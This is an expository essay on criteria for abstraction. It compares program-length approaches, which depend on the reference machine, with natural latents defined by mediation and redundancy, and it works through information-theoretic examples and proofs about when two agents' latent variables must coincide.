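# Redundancy and Conditional Independence as Criteria for Abstractions: Do They Avoid the Arbitrariness of Program Length?

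## Program length, Shannon information and the problem of the reference machine

An abstraction is a description that keeps some of the information about a thing and discards the rest. Temperature, for example, summarizes the motions of an enormous number of molecules in a single number, which is enough for most predictions about a cup of tea. A theory of abstraction needs a criterion for which information to keep. One approach, from data compression, is to find the shortest computer program that prints the data and treat the part that could be reused for other data of the same kind as the abstraction. Another, from probability, is to look for a variable that accounts for all the dependence among several other variables and that an observer could determine from any one of them. John Wentworth's work on natural latents and Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation both take the probabilistic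 approach.

A well-known weakness of the compression answer is that program length depends on the programming language, so the abstraction it selects may depend on the language too. The probabilistic answer is defined without reference to a programming language. The main open question about it is whether it avoids the arbitrariness or only moves it into the choice of variables and probabilities. Stating that question properly requires some information theory.

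### Two ways to count bits

Claude Shannon's theory starts from a random variable X, a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. Its entropy is the average number of bits it takes to specify the value:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

The entropy of a coin flip is 1 bit if the coin is fair and about 0.47 bits if it lands heads nine times in ten. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in Y once X is known. Let Y be the roll of a fair die and let X be whether the roll is odd or even. Then H(Y) = log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits, and H(Y|X) = log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, because three equally likely faces remain. The difference, here exactly 1 bit, is the mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when the two are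 independent.

Shannon proved that no code for describing outcomes can have an expected length below the entropy, and that good codes come very close to it. The essay *Condensation*, an introduction to Eisenstat's theory, gives the example of Alice, who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. If most visitors are starlings, she can leave the species blank for starlings and write it down only for the others. How much ink this saves depends on how accurate her probabilities are.

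Shannon's measure assumes a source with known probabilities. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) gives the example of a source that can emit only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, even if each message is as long and intricate as an encyclopedia. Andrei Kolmogorov thought the probabilistic measure suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he did not see how to apply it to a novel.

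Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object without reference to a source that produced it. The complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x on a fixed reference machine and then halts. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it, and only the 13 or so bits that encode the number 10,000 vary with the string's length. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand has a complexity more than 10 bits below n. No algorithm computes K in general, although longer searches yield better upper bounds.

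Program length and Shannon information agree on average. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the length of the shortest program for a string of n biased coin tosses as n times the entropy of one toss, plus terms that grow more slowly than n. Strings from a 90/10 coin compress to about 47% of their length.

### From a short program to a candidate abstraction

The shortest program for a string is not yet an abstraction, because it can contain noise as well as structure. *Meaningful Information* points out that the shortest program for a run of fair coin tosses is almost always the run itself, which has no redundancy and is all noise. To isolate the structure in a string, one has to split its description into a part for the structure and a part for the noise.

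A two-part code first describes a model, then gives the information needed to recover the data from that model. In Kolmogorov's version, the model is a finite set S of strings that includes the data string x, and the second part is the position of x in a list of S, which takes log₂|S| bits. The total length is K(S) + log₂|S| bits.

Suppose x records a million tosses of the 90/10 coin, 900,000 of them heads. The set of all million-bit strings takes very few bits to describe but leaves an index of a million bits, so everything counts as noise. At the other extreme, the set {x} needs no index but takes as many bits to describe as x itself, about 469,000, so everything counts as structure. Any statistician would pick the set of all million-bit strings with exactly 900,000 heads, which takes a few dozen bits to describe on top of a short fixed routine and leaves an index of about 469,000 bits.

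The formal rule gives the same result. It selects the shortest model whose two-part total is within a small allowance of K(x). This model is the (minimal) algorithmic sufficient statistic, and its length is the sophistication of x. The remaining index is noise, because it can't be compressed much further. The model is also reusable, since another million tosses of the same coin will need a new index but nearly the same model.

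Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, state the rule with programs in place of sets. The sophistication of x with slack s is the least length |p| of a program p that halts on every input, prints x on some input d, and satisfies |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + s. Kolmogorov's structure function, which *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) uses to define emergence, shows the same trade-off as a curve. For each limit on the model's length in bits, the curve gives the smallest log₂|S| of any model within that limit. The curve falls as the limit rises, and the sufficient statistic lies where it first meets the line on which the lengths of model and index add up to K(x).

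### The invariance theorem and the size of its constant

All of these lengths refer to one machine. The standard defence is the invariance theorem: for any two universal machines there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

A machine is universal if it can run the programs of every other machine, given suitable instructions first. For any two universal machines, the lengths of the shortest programs that print x, K₁(x) and K₂(x), differ by at most a constant c that does not depend on x. Suppose machine 1 runs LISP and machine 2 runs Java, and let s₁ be the length of a Java simulator written in LISP. If p is the shortest Java program that prints x, then the simulator followed by p is a LISP program that prints x, so K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + s₁. A LISP simulator written in Java, of length s₂, gives K₂(x) ≤ K₁(x) + s₂. The constant c is the larger of s₁ and s₂, which are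 the same for every x. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) state the same result, with a different constant, for conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints x when given another string as input.

*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects estimates of the size of c. Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. Leonid Levin hoped for tens of bits. John Tromp compressed a universal program to 425 bits in combinatory logic, a very simple formalism for computation. The paper's own rough estimate is much larger. An interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes on 8-bit computers, which suggests constants between 10⁴ and 10⁵ bits.

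If c is a modest 300 bits, a change of that size is negligible for a one-gigabyte file, at about four millionths of one percent of its 8 billion bits. But suppose two models fit some data equally well and have program lengths of 200 and 230 bits on one machine. On the other machine, the first could need as many as 500 bits and the second only a handful. The theorem allows either ranking, so it cannot be used to choose between models of this size. Models are usually this small. In the coin example, the useful part was a few dozen bits long, while the index was 469,000 bits long.

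Levin also wanted a small constant because complexity often appears in an exponent. Bauwens and colleagues give the example of testing whether a coin is fair. A record of 1,000 tosses with a complexity of 900 bits counts against fairness about as strongly as a p-value of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. On a machine where the same record has a complexity of 1,000 bits, it provides no evidence against fairness.

The constant c also has no upper bound across all pairs of machines. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example in which s is the result of a million fair coin tosses. The example uses a machine that prints s when its input is the single bit 0 and, when its input starts with a 1, runs the rest of the input on an ordinary universal machine. This machine is universal, and its programs for everything else are only one bit longer than on the ordinary machine. Yet s, a string of a million random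 bits, has a complexity of 1 on it. The machine looks absurd, but the definition of universality does not exclude it.

### What happens to the division into model and noise

The invariance theorem bounds how much the total length of a description can change between reference machines, but an abstraction is only part of a description. Some stability still carries over. When the theorem is applied to each model S separately, K(S) changes by at most c and log₂|S| does not change, so the structure-function curve shifts horizontally by at most c. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) cites a result of Vitányi's that the curve is nearly the same whether the models are finite sets, computable probability distributions or functions that always halt.

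The sufficient statistic is one point on that curve, and small differences in total length determine which point. In the coin example, {x} and the set of strings with 900,000 heads have almost the same total. If a machine adds 100 bits to the description of every model except sets with a single member, and the slack is 50 bits, the larger set no longer qualifies and {x} becomes the sufficient statistic. No total has changed by much more than 100 bits, but the "abstraction" has grown from a few dozen bits to 469,000.

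Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, found that many published definitions fail in similar ways. Their slides, *The problem of Sophistication*, describe universal machines on which the single-member models always beat the rest by an arbitrarily large margin.

The natural repair, widening the slack until it exceeds such penalties, risks the opposite failure. The model "run whatever program comes next" has a fixed length, comes within a constant of K(x) for every string, and puts all the structure into the part that is supposed to be noise. Most definitions exclude it by admitting only models that halt on every input. Bloem and colleagues get around the exclusion with a simulator that stops after a number of steps set by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no ordinary computation would reach the limit. This simulator always halts, and on some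 machines it is the selected model for practically every string anyone would encounter.

Sophistication can be unstable even when the machine is fixed. Antunes and colleagues prove that for infinitely many strings, a small increase in the slack, from s to s plus a multiple of log s, lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of the slack rather than a single value. This result is probably less damaging than it seems, because it concerns special strings, and researchers in the field believe that strings typical only of very complex sets are unlikely to occur in a statistical experiment. The rigged machines are a more serious problem because they distort the answer for ordinary data. Bloem and colleagues suspect that structure cannot be measured objectively, though they admit that their general arguments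 are informal.

### The search for a privileged machine

These problems would disappear if everyone agreed on one reference machine. Levin proposed one, Gregory Chaitin built another around a version of LISP, and Tromp computed explicit constants for his own. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody else seems to have made essential use of Levin's or Chaitin's machine.

Solomonoff's stricter definition of the reference machine does not reduce the choice of complexity functions. Kolmogorov required only that the machine be optimal, meaning that its complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Ray Solomonoff required that the machine also imitate any other once a fixed string is put in front of the input. This excludes some optimal machines, but Bauwens and colleagues prove that every complexity function of an optimal machine is also the complexity function of some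 machine that meets Solomonoff's condition.

Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily other machines emulate them. Machine C emulates machine D by a bit string b if, once C has read b, it behaves exactly like D on all later input. The rigged machine emulates the ordinary one after a single bit, but the ordinary one needs a specific string of about a million bits to emulate the rigged one. Müller considered a random walk that starts at any universal machine and, after each random input bit, moves to the machine now being emulated, keeping to universal machines throughout. Such a walk should rarely reach a rigged machine. If the share of time it spends at each machine converged to a fixed distribution, those shares could serve as weights in an average over machines, and rigged machines would get little weight.

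Müller proved that it does not settle. The proof constructs a sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which Mᵢ turns into Mᵢ₊₁ after i random bits with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. These probabilities multiply to about 0.29, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of following the sequence forever and never coming back.

A second, more explanatory proof applies any computable one-to-one relabelling of strings to the output of every machine. If C emulated D by b before the relabelling, then relabelled C emulates relabelled D by the same b, so the network of emulations is unchanged. A stationary distribution would therefore have to give a string the same probability as each of its infinitely many relabelled versions. That probability would have to be zero, which contradicts the fact that some machine with positive weight prints the string. Müller does find restricted families of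 machines with a stationary distribution, but relabelling any such family yields another that works equally well, and nothing marks one of them as the natural choice.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail. The proofs cover only measures built from emulation, and the wider claim is an argument by analogy. The argument is still a good one, because anyone who broke the tie by preferring the simpler relabelling would need a way to measure the simplicity of relabellings, which requires a reference machine.

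Bauwens and colleagues note that changing the reference machine leaves many standard results intact, because those results already allow for an additive constant. Other results depend on the machine. For example, every complexity is an even number on some universal machines and an odd number on others.

*Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2026) gives a less trivial example. A string is random if its complexity is at least its length. Suppose a computer could look up whether any given string is random, without computing it. Earlier work had produced a universal machine for which this lookup would let the computer solve the halting problem, deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length. Milovanov constructs a universal machine for which it would not. The construction resembles Müller's rigged machine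 in that an input beginning with d zeros goes to an ordinary machine, while an input beginning with a 1 goes to a function designed to defeat every possible method. Complexities on the new machine exceed those on the ordinary one by at most d bits, yet the choice of machine still changes the answer to a yes-or-no question about computation.

### A test for language-independence

Müller illustrates relabelling with a box of gas. One physicist records the particles' positions and then their velocities, and another records the velocities first. A computable relabelling turns either record into the other, and the gas is the same, but the complexities of the two records can differ. This suggests testing whether a definition of abstraction gives the same answer under every change of description that leaves the facts alone. If it does, it is language-independent. The sufficient statistic fails this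 test because changing the reference machine can produce an entirely different model without changing any fact about the data.

Shannon's quantities do better, at least at first, because they depend only on probabilities and involve no reference machine. If letters replace the numbers on a die, or any other one-to-one rule changes the labels, the roll still has 2.58 bits of entropy and still shares 1 bit with the parity of the original number.

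But someone has to supply the formula's random variables and a distribution over them. The 1 bit of mutual information between the face of the die and its parity depends on someone having chosen those two variables. It also depends on the distribution, so a gambler who is certain that the die always lands even would calculate zero bits. Eisenstat calls the inputs to his theory "given variables" and avoids the word "observable" because, according to *Condensation*, dividing observations into variables already puts a conceptual frame on them. Swapping the labels on a die is plainly a change of description, but it is harder to say whether dividing the same observations into different variables is one too.

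## Mediation and redundancy: the two conditions and when both can hold

Suppose the given variables X₁, …, Xₙ and the probability of each combination of their values are already chosen. Adding a latent variable Λ means specifying the probability of each value of Λ for each of those combinations. This doesn't change the probabilities of the given variables. Almost anything counts as a latent variable, including a copy of X₁ or the toss of an unrelated coin. Mediation and redundancy together exclude nearly all of these candidates.

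### The two conditions and their errors

Mediation means that the given variables are independent of each other given Λ. Written out, their joint distribution with Λ factors:

P(x₁, …, xₙ, λ) = P(λ) · P(x₁|λ) · … · P(xₙ|λ)

Whatever two of the given variables have in common has to pass through Λ. Real distributions rarely factor exactly, so the approximate condition needs a measure of how far a distribution is from its factored version. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

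D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

This is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to encode outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. A code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss of a 90/10 coin, while the best code averages 0.47 bits, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. The mediation error of Λ is the divergence between the true joint distribution and the product on the right-hand side of the equation above, so it is zero exactly when the equation holds. For two given variables X₁ and X₂, it equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), their mutual information conditional on Λ.

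Redundancy means that an observer can determine Λ from each given variable alone. In the exact case there are functions f₁, …, fₙ such that Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i. In the approximate case,

H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle picture cut into small patches. The bicycle's color is redundant to the extent that one can infer it from any single patch.

Requiring low conditional entropy is stricter than requiring that Λ can be guessed accurately from Xᵢ. If H(Λ|Xᵢ) is ε bits, the best guess is wrong at most a fraction ε/2 of the time, but a guess can be nearly always right even when the conditional entropy is large. Suppose Λ is zero 99.9% of the time and otherwise a random string of a million bits, and Xᵢ carries no information about it. Guessing zero is then right 99.9% of the time, but H(Λ|Xᵢ) is about 1,000 bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural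 Latents*, the 2024 post that introduced the entropy version of the condition, notes that it may not match other notions of one variable determining another.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy, exactly or within a stated error.

### Each condition alone is cheap

A copy of X₁ always mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once X₁ is known, X₂ can't add any information about it. A constant is always redundant, because an observer knows its value without looking at either variable. Neither is useful as an abstraction, since the copy keeps all the noise in X₁ and the constant carries no information.

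In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen calculate the errors of these trivial candidates on the other condition. The constant has a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂), because it explains none of the dependence between the variables. The copy of X₁ has a redundancy error of H(X₁|X₂), the uncertainty about X₁ that remains when X₂ is known. Every pair of variables therefore has an approximate natural latent whose error is no larger than the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). A natural latent that is claimed to be interesting should have a smaller error than this.

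The margin can be very large. A comment on the post describes two random strings of 2k bits whose first k bits agree and whose other bits are independent, so all three quantities equal k. With k = 1,000, every trivial candidate misses one of the conditions by 1,000 bits, while the shared first half satisfies both exactly.

In general, the trade-off depends on how much information Λ carries. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* writes the sum of the redundancy errors as

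Σ H(Λ|Xᵢ) = n·H(Λ) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ)

Each bit added to Λ increases the first term by n bits, and this is offset only to the extent that every given variable contains that bit. Among the best available candidates, a larger H(Λ) lowers the mediation error and raises the redundancy errors. This trade-off occurs in the range between the largest variable that is still perfectly redundant and the smallest that still mediates perfectly. A natural latent exists when these two coincide. The argument assumes that some function of the given variables has any given entropy, which isn't true of variables with only a few values, so the smooth curve is an idealization.

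### When both hold exactly

Two given variables are enough to derive the existence condition. Redundancy requires functions f₁ and f₂ such that

f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = Λ with probability 1

Wentworth and Lorell call this a deterministic constraint between the variables, because the two functions always agree. Mediation then requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given the value on which the functions agree. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some value that can be computed from either one alone. Any such value is itself a natural latent.

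The condition is visible in a table of the joint distribution, with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. When the rows and columns are sorted by the value of Λ, all the probability lies in rectangular blocks along the diagonal, and no two blocks share a row or a column. Inside each block, X₁ and X₂ are independent.

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, give a simple example. Let A, B and C be independent fair bits, with X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C). The joint probability table of X₁ and X₂ has two blocks of four equally likely cells, and A is a natural latent. Now let X₁ be 1 if A and B are both 1 and 0 otherwise, and let X₂ be the same function of A and C. A still mediates, but X₁ = 0 doesn't determine A. X₁ and X₂ have about 0.07 bits of mutual information and no exact natural latent.

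We can check mechanically whether both conditions can hold for a given table. If a value of X₁ and a value of X₂ can occur together, every redundant variable must give them the same label. Linking all such pairs sorts the values into groups, and these groups are the finest labels that both variables determine. Karakasis and Saad describe two traffic cameras with different vocabularies. One labels a vehicle "car" where the other distinguishes "sedan" from "SUV", so the three labels form one group, light vehicles. The last step is to check whether X₁ and X₂ are independent within each group.

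An exact natural latent that isn't constant therefore requires some combinations of values to be impossible. If every combination has some probability, however small, all the values form a single group and Λ must be constant. A constant mediates between the variables only if they are already independent.

### Temperature in separated chunks of gas

The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, and it satisfies the conditions only approximately. The given variables are the detailed molecular states of several chunks of the gas, each far larger than a molecule. The temperature is approximately redundant because one chunk is enough to estimate it very precisely, and estimates from different chunks almost always agree closely. It also approximately mediates between distant chunks. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once the temperature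 is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about the details of another.

Two chunks will agree on the temperature to a tenth of a degree but not to a billionth, so redundancy holds only for a suitably rounded temperature. Neighboring chunks also interact across their boundary, which is why Wentworth and Lorell require some distance between them. Even then, the chunks are independent given the temperature only under an ordinary observer's probabilities. If one side of the container started out cold, the present molecular states all evolved from that starting point under deterministic laws, and an observer with unlimited computing power could find dependence between distant chunks that the temperature doesn't capture.

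### Two older measures of common information

Information theorists studied the two conditions separately in the 1970s. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner asked for the largest variable that two parties could each compute from their own data. Their common information is the entropy of that variable:

GK(X₁;X₂) = max H(Λ) over all exactly redundant Λ

Two years later Aaron Wyner asked how much information a variable must carry to explain the dependence between two others. His common information belongs to the cheapest mediator:

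WY(X₁;X₂) = min I(X₁,X₂;Λ) over all exact mediators Λ

Mutual information always lies between the two:

GK(X₁;X₂) ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ WY(X₁;X₂)

The first inequality holds because two variables that both contain Λ share at least H(Λ) bits. The second holds because a mediator must contain all the information X₁ gives about X₂, which is I(X₁;X₂) bits. If a variable is both redundant and a mediator, its entropy is at most and at least I(X₁;X₂), so all three quantities equal its entropy. Conversely, GK equals the mutual information only if the largest shared variable also mediates. The three quantities therefore coincide exactly when a natural latent exists, and the natural latent then contains I(X₁;X₂) bits, apart from any irrelevant noise added to it.

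The gap can be very wide. Two normally distributed quantities with a correlation of 0.999 have about 4.5 bits of mutual information, but GK is zero because no non-constant function of one always equals a function of the other. Temperature readings from two chunks of gas are roughly like this. Karakasis and Saad cite Hans Witsenhausen's result that, under mild conditions, GK is positive only if some function of X₁ and some function of X₂ have a correlation of exactly 1.

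### Two bits that usually agree

In Wyner's example, X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The pairs 00 and 11 each have probability 0.45, and the pairs 01 and 10 each have probability 0.05. All four pairs can occur, so GK is zero.

Write h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The mutual information is

I(X₁;X₂) = 1 − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

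Wyner's cheapest mediator is a hidden bit halfway between X₁ and X₂, so that each of them is a noisy copy of it with the same error rate a. Two errors cancel, so X₁ and X₂ disagree with probability 2a(1 − a). Setting this to 0.1 gives a = ½(1 − √0.8), about 0.053, and

WY(X₁;X₂) = 1 + h(0.1) − 2h(a) = 1 + 0.469 − 2(0.298) = 0.873 bits

The values 0, 0.531 and 0.873 are all different, so no exact natural latent exists. The errors of the obvious candidates, in bits, show how each one falls short:

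| Candidate for Λ | Mediation error | Redundancy error from X₁ | Redundancy error from X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Wyner's hidden bit | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

Wyner's figure also applies to sending data over a shared channel. Suppose a sender has a long record of both bits, and one receiver wants the X₁ record while another wants the X₂ record. The sender has one channel that reaches both receivers and a private channel to each. Sending both records takes at least H(X₁,X₂) = 1.469 bits per pair. To stay at that minimum, the sender must put at least 0.873 bits on the common channel, which leaves 0.298 bits for each private channel.

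The example also shows why the theory of natural latents needs an error term. If X₂ were a perfect copy of X₁, both bits would contain the same natural latent and GK would be 1 bit. With one error in a million, GK drops to zero, although the mutual information is still 0.99998 bits. The approximate conditions are barely affected, since a copy of X₁ still mediates perfectly and its redundancy error is only about 0.00002 bits. Information theorists have also allowed for small errors. Karakasis and Saad describe a relaxation by Salamatian and colleagues that accepts a function f of X₁ when H(f(X₁)|X₂) ≤ δ, which is the approximate redundancy condition.

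### More than two variables: strong and weak redundancy

Adding a variable can destroy a natural latent. In an example equivalent to one from Karakasis and Saad, each pair among three people has watched a fair coin toss that the third person didn't see. For any two people, the toss they both saw is an exact natural latent of 1 bit. For all three together, GK falls to zero because no toss was seen by all three. Wyner's common information rises to 3 bits because a mediator now has to contain the results of all three tosses. In general, adding variables never increases GK or decreases Wyner's common information.

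The three people do have a natural latent if the redundancy condition is weaker. Strong redundancy is the condition defined above, in which each variable alone determines Λ. Weak redundancy asks only that Λ survive the removal of any one variable:

H(Λ|all the given variables except Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Let Λ be the list of all three tosses. It mediates, and any two of the people can reconstruct it together, so it satisfies weak redundancy exactly. With only two given variables, the forms of redundancy are equivalent, because removing one variable leaves only the other.

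Statistical quantities, such as the bias of a die rolled a thousand times, usually fit the weak form better, since no single roll reveals the bias. Everyday concepts fit neither form well. Nobody could recognize a dog from one of its atoms, so strong redundancy fails. Weak redundancy holds but greatly understates how redundant the information is, because a dog minus half its atoms would often still be recognizable. In a comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a reader proposes a scale between the two forms. One lists the groups of variables that each suffice to determine Λ and prefers a latent variable with many small groups of this kind. This describes the dog better, but the comment offers no theorem for the intermediate cases.

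### Deterministic and stochastic natural latents

The redundancy condition used so far is deterministic, in that an observer of Xᵢ can work out Λ itself. The original work on natural latents used a stochastic version, which for two variables is

I(X₂;Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and I(X₁;Λ|X₂) ≤ ε

Under the stochastic condition, an observer of X₁ may still be unsure about Λ, but also learning X₂ would tell them nothing more about it. The deterministic condition implies the stochastic one, because X₂ can't supply more information about Λ than the observer of X₁ lacks.

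Another comment on the same post gives the example of a room whose temperature determines whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person in the room has goose bumps. Given the temperature, the two signs are independent. If both change at the same threshold, then given one sign, the other adds nothing about the temperature. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, though neither sign is enough to determine its exact value. The temperature also contains a deterministic natural latent, namely which side of the threshold it is on.

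This always works in the exact case, because of a general result proved in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026). If Λ satisfies both stochastic redundancy conditions with zero error, then it is independent of X₁ and X₂ given the largest variable that each of them determines. In terms of the table, Λ carries information about X₁ and X₂ only through the block label. If Λ also mediates, the block label is a natural latent by itself, and anything else in Λ is noise unrelated to X₁ or X₂.

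When the conditions hold only approximately, a noisy latent can have a smaller total error than any deterministic one. For the two bits that disagree 10% of the time, the smallest total of deterministic errors for any function of the bits is 0.469 bits, which a copy of one bit achieves. Now let Λ be a noisy bit that matches X₁ and X₂ with probability 0.96 when they agree and is a coin toss when they don't. Its mediation error is about 0.06 bits and each of its stochastic redundancy errors is about 0.105, for a total of 0.27. The open question was whether this advantage could grow without limit. If it could, the stochastic and deterministic versions of the redundancy condition would define different theories of abstraction, and some stochastic natural latents with very small errors would have no deterministic counterpart with small errors.

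In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for a proof that a good stochastic natural latent always implies a comparably good deterministic one. Wentworth and David Lorell published a proof themselves that August. The first step was to resample Λ, replacing it with a value drawn at random from its distribution given just one of the two variables. The new variable satisfies one redundancy condition perfectly by construction. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* had argued that the new variable's error on the other condition was at most nine times the original error.

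The factor of nine came from a geometric argument. Wentworth and Lorell first considered a version of Λ that takes Λ's value only rarely and is otherwise blank. Blanking shrinks all the errors in the same proportion, so proving the bound for tiny errors seemed sufficient. The KL divergence between two nearly identical distributions behaves like a squared distance. Three steps, each at most √ε long, cover a distance of at most 3√ε, which squares to 9ε.

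The flaw was in the approximation, which requires the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome to be close to 1. Blanking doesn't ensure this. If the distributions give an outcome probabilities zp and zq, the ratio is q/p however small z becomes. Harwood and Gillen, who had hoped to improve the factor of nine, found the mistake after about 20 hours working on the proof. They had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and with Lorell's help they found others in which it grew without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in earlier numerical searches but had attributed them to numerical error.

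The counterexamples refuted the resampling step but not the conjecture itself. As a partial result, *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* proves that any function of the two variables has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂). In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen reported that the best deterministic total in their searches was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic total. They had checked two-valued variables thoroughly and three-valued variables less reliably, and they had no proof.

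In August 2026, Lorell completed a proof, with the help of language models and the proof checker Lean, that for any two given variables with finitely many values, some function of them has deterministic errors whose sum is at most C times the sum of the stochastic errors of any latent variable. The first proof had C = 1771, and later proofs reduced it to 96. The best possible constant is at least 1.948, slightly above the worst ratio in Harwood and Gillen's searches. Further Lean proofs cover any number of given variables and both strong and weak redundancy, with a bound that depends on the number of variables.

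The theorem has to be about the sum of the errors, because a function of the variables can't always match each error separately. For the two bits, let Λ be a copy of X₁ that is blank 99% of the time. Its mediation error is 1% lower than the constant's, and its redundancy errors total only 0.0047 bits. A constant can't match this mediation error, and every non-constant function of the bits has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as much.

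This settles the question in principle, but the current constant is too large for most practical uses. In the two-bit example, copying X₁ already achieves a total error of 0.469 bits. A factor of 96 would improve on that only if some stochastic latent had a total error below 0.005 bits.

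## Why two agents must find the same latent variable, and what the theorem assumes

The main argument for combining mediation with redundancy is a theorem about translation between agents. The theorem addresses a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized, which is that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have completely different internal structures. If that happened often, one person's concepts might have no counterpart in another's.

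Different agents' concepts seem to match quite well in practice. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before hearing it. Researchers also find what look like human concepts inside neural networks that nobody designed to contain them. But we can't tell from these observations which concepts are certain to have a counterpart in another agent, or why.

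### Alice, Bob and the guarantee

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two variables, X₁ and X₂. Their models assign the same probability to every combination of values, so no observation of these variables could favor one model over the other. The models may still be quite different internally. Alice's has a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob's has Λᴮ, and the only requirement is that each latent mediates between X₁ and X₂.

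Alice wants to be certain that her latent variable, Λᴬ, is a function of Bob's, Λᴮ, without knowing which one he uses. If it is, a table could list the value of Λᴬ for each value of Λᴮ.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has this guarantee exactly when her latent variable is natural. Most of the proof establishes a more general result, that any mediator determines any redundant variable.

### The proof

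Let Λ be a mediator and let Λ′ be a variable that X₁ and X₂ each determine. Neither has to be a natural latent.

In the exact case, the value of Λ determines the value of Λ′. Suppose instead that some value of Λ left both Λ′ = 0 and Λ′ = 1 possible. Then, given that value of Λ, X₁ could have a value that implies Λ′ = 0, and X₂ could have a value that implies Λ′ = 1. Because Λ mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so any value still possible for X₁ can occur with any value still possible for X₂, including these two. Λ′ would then be both 0 and 1, which is impossible.

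The approximate case replaces "impossible" with a number of bits. Let ε_med be the mediation error of Λ, and let ε_red be the larger of the two redundancy errors of Λ′, H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂). The theorem for two given variables is

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The proof starts by splitting the left-hand side in two:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁)

Someone who knows Λ may still be uncertain about Λ′. The first term is the part of this uncertainty that learning X₁ would remove, and the second is the part that would remain. The second term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), because knowing Λ as well as X₁ can't make Λ′ more uncertain on average. H(Λ′|X₁) is at most ε_red, so the second term is too.

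For the first term, bring in X₂:

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ)

This holds because X₁ provides at least as much information about Λ′ and X₂ together as it does about Λ′ alone. The information about the pair then splits as well:

I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ) = I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂)

In words, X₁ provides some information about X₂, and some further information about Λ′ to an observer who already knows X₂. The information about X₂ is the mediation error, ε_med. The further information about Λ′ can't exceed that observer's remaining uncertainty about Λ′, which is at most H(Λ′|X₂) and therefore at most ε_red. Adding the three pieces gives the bound.

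Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound with diagrams. They draw an arrow from Λ to each of X₁ and X₂, then attach a copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂. Each attachment adds at most ε_red to the diagram's error. In the finished diagram, the two copies of Λ′ are independent given Λ. A variable can be independent of its own copy given Λ only if Λ leaves no uncertainty about it, so Λ must determine Λ′.

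No smaller bound holds in general. Let S, U and V be tosses of three fair coins, with X₁ = (S, U), X₂ = (S, V) and Λ′ = (S, U, V), and let Λ be a constant. The mediation error of Λ is 1 bit because X₁ and X₂ share S, which a constant cannot explain. Each redundancy error of Λ′ is 1 bit because X₁ lacks V and X₂ lacks U. The bound is therefore 3 bits, which equals the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ.

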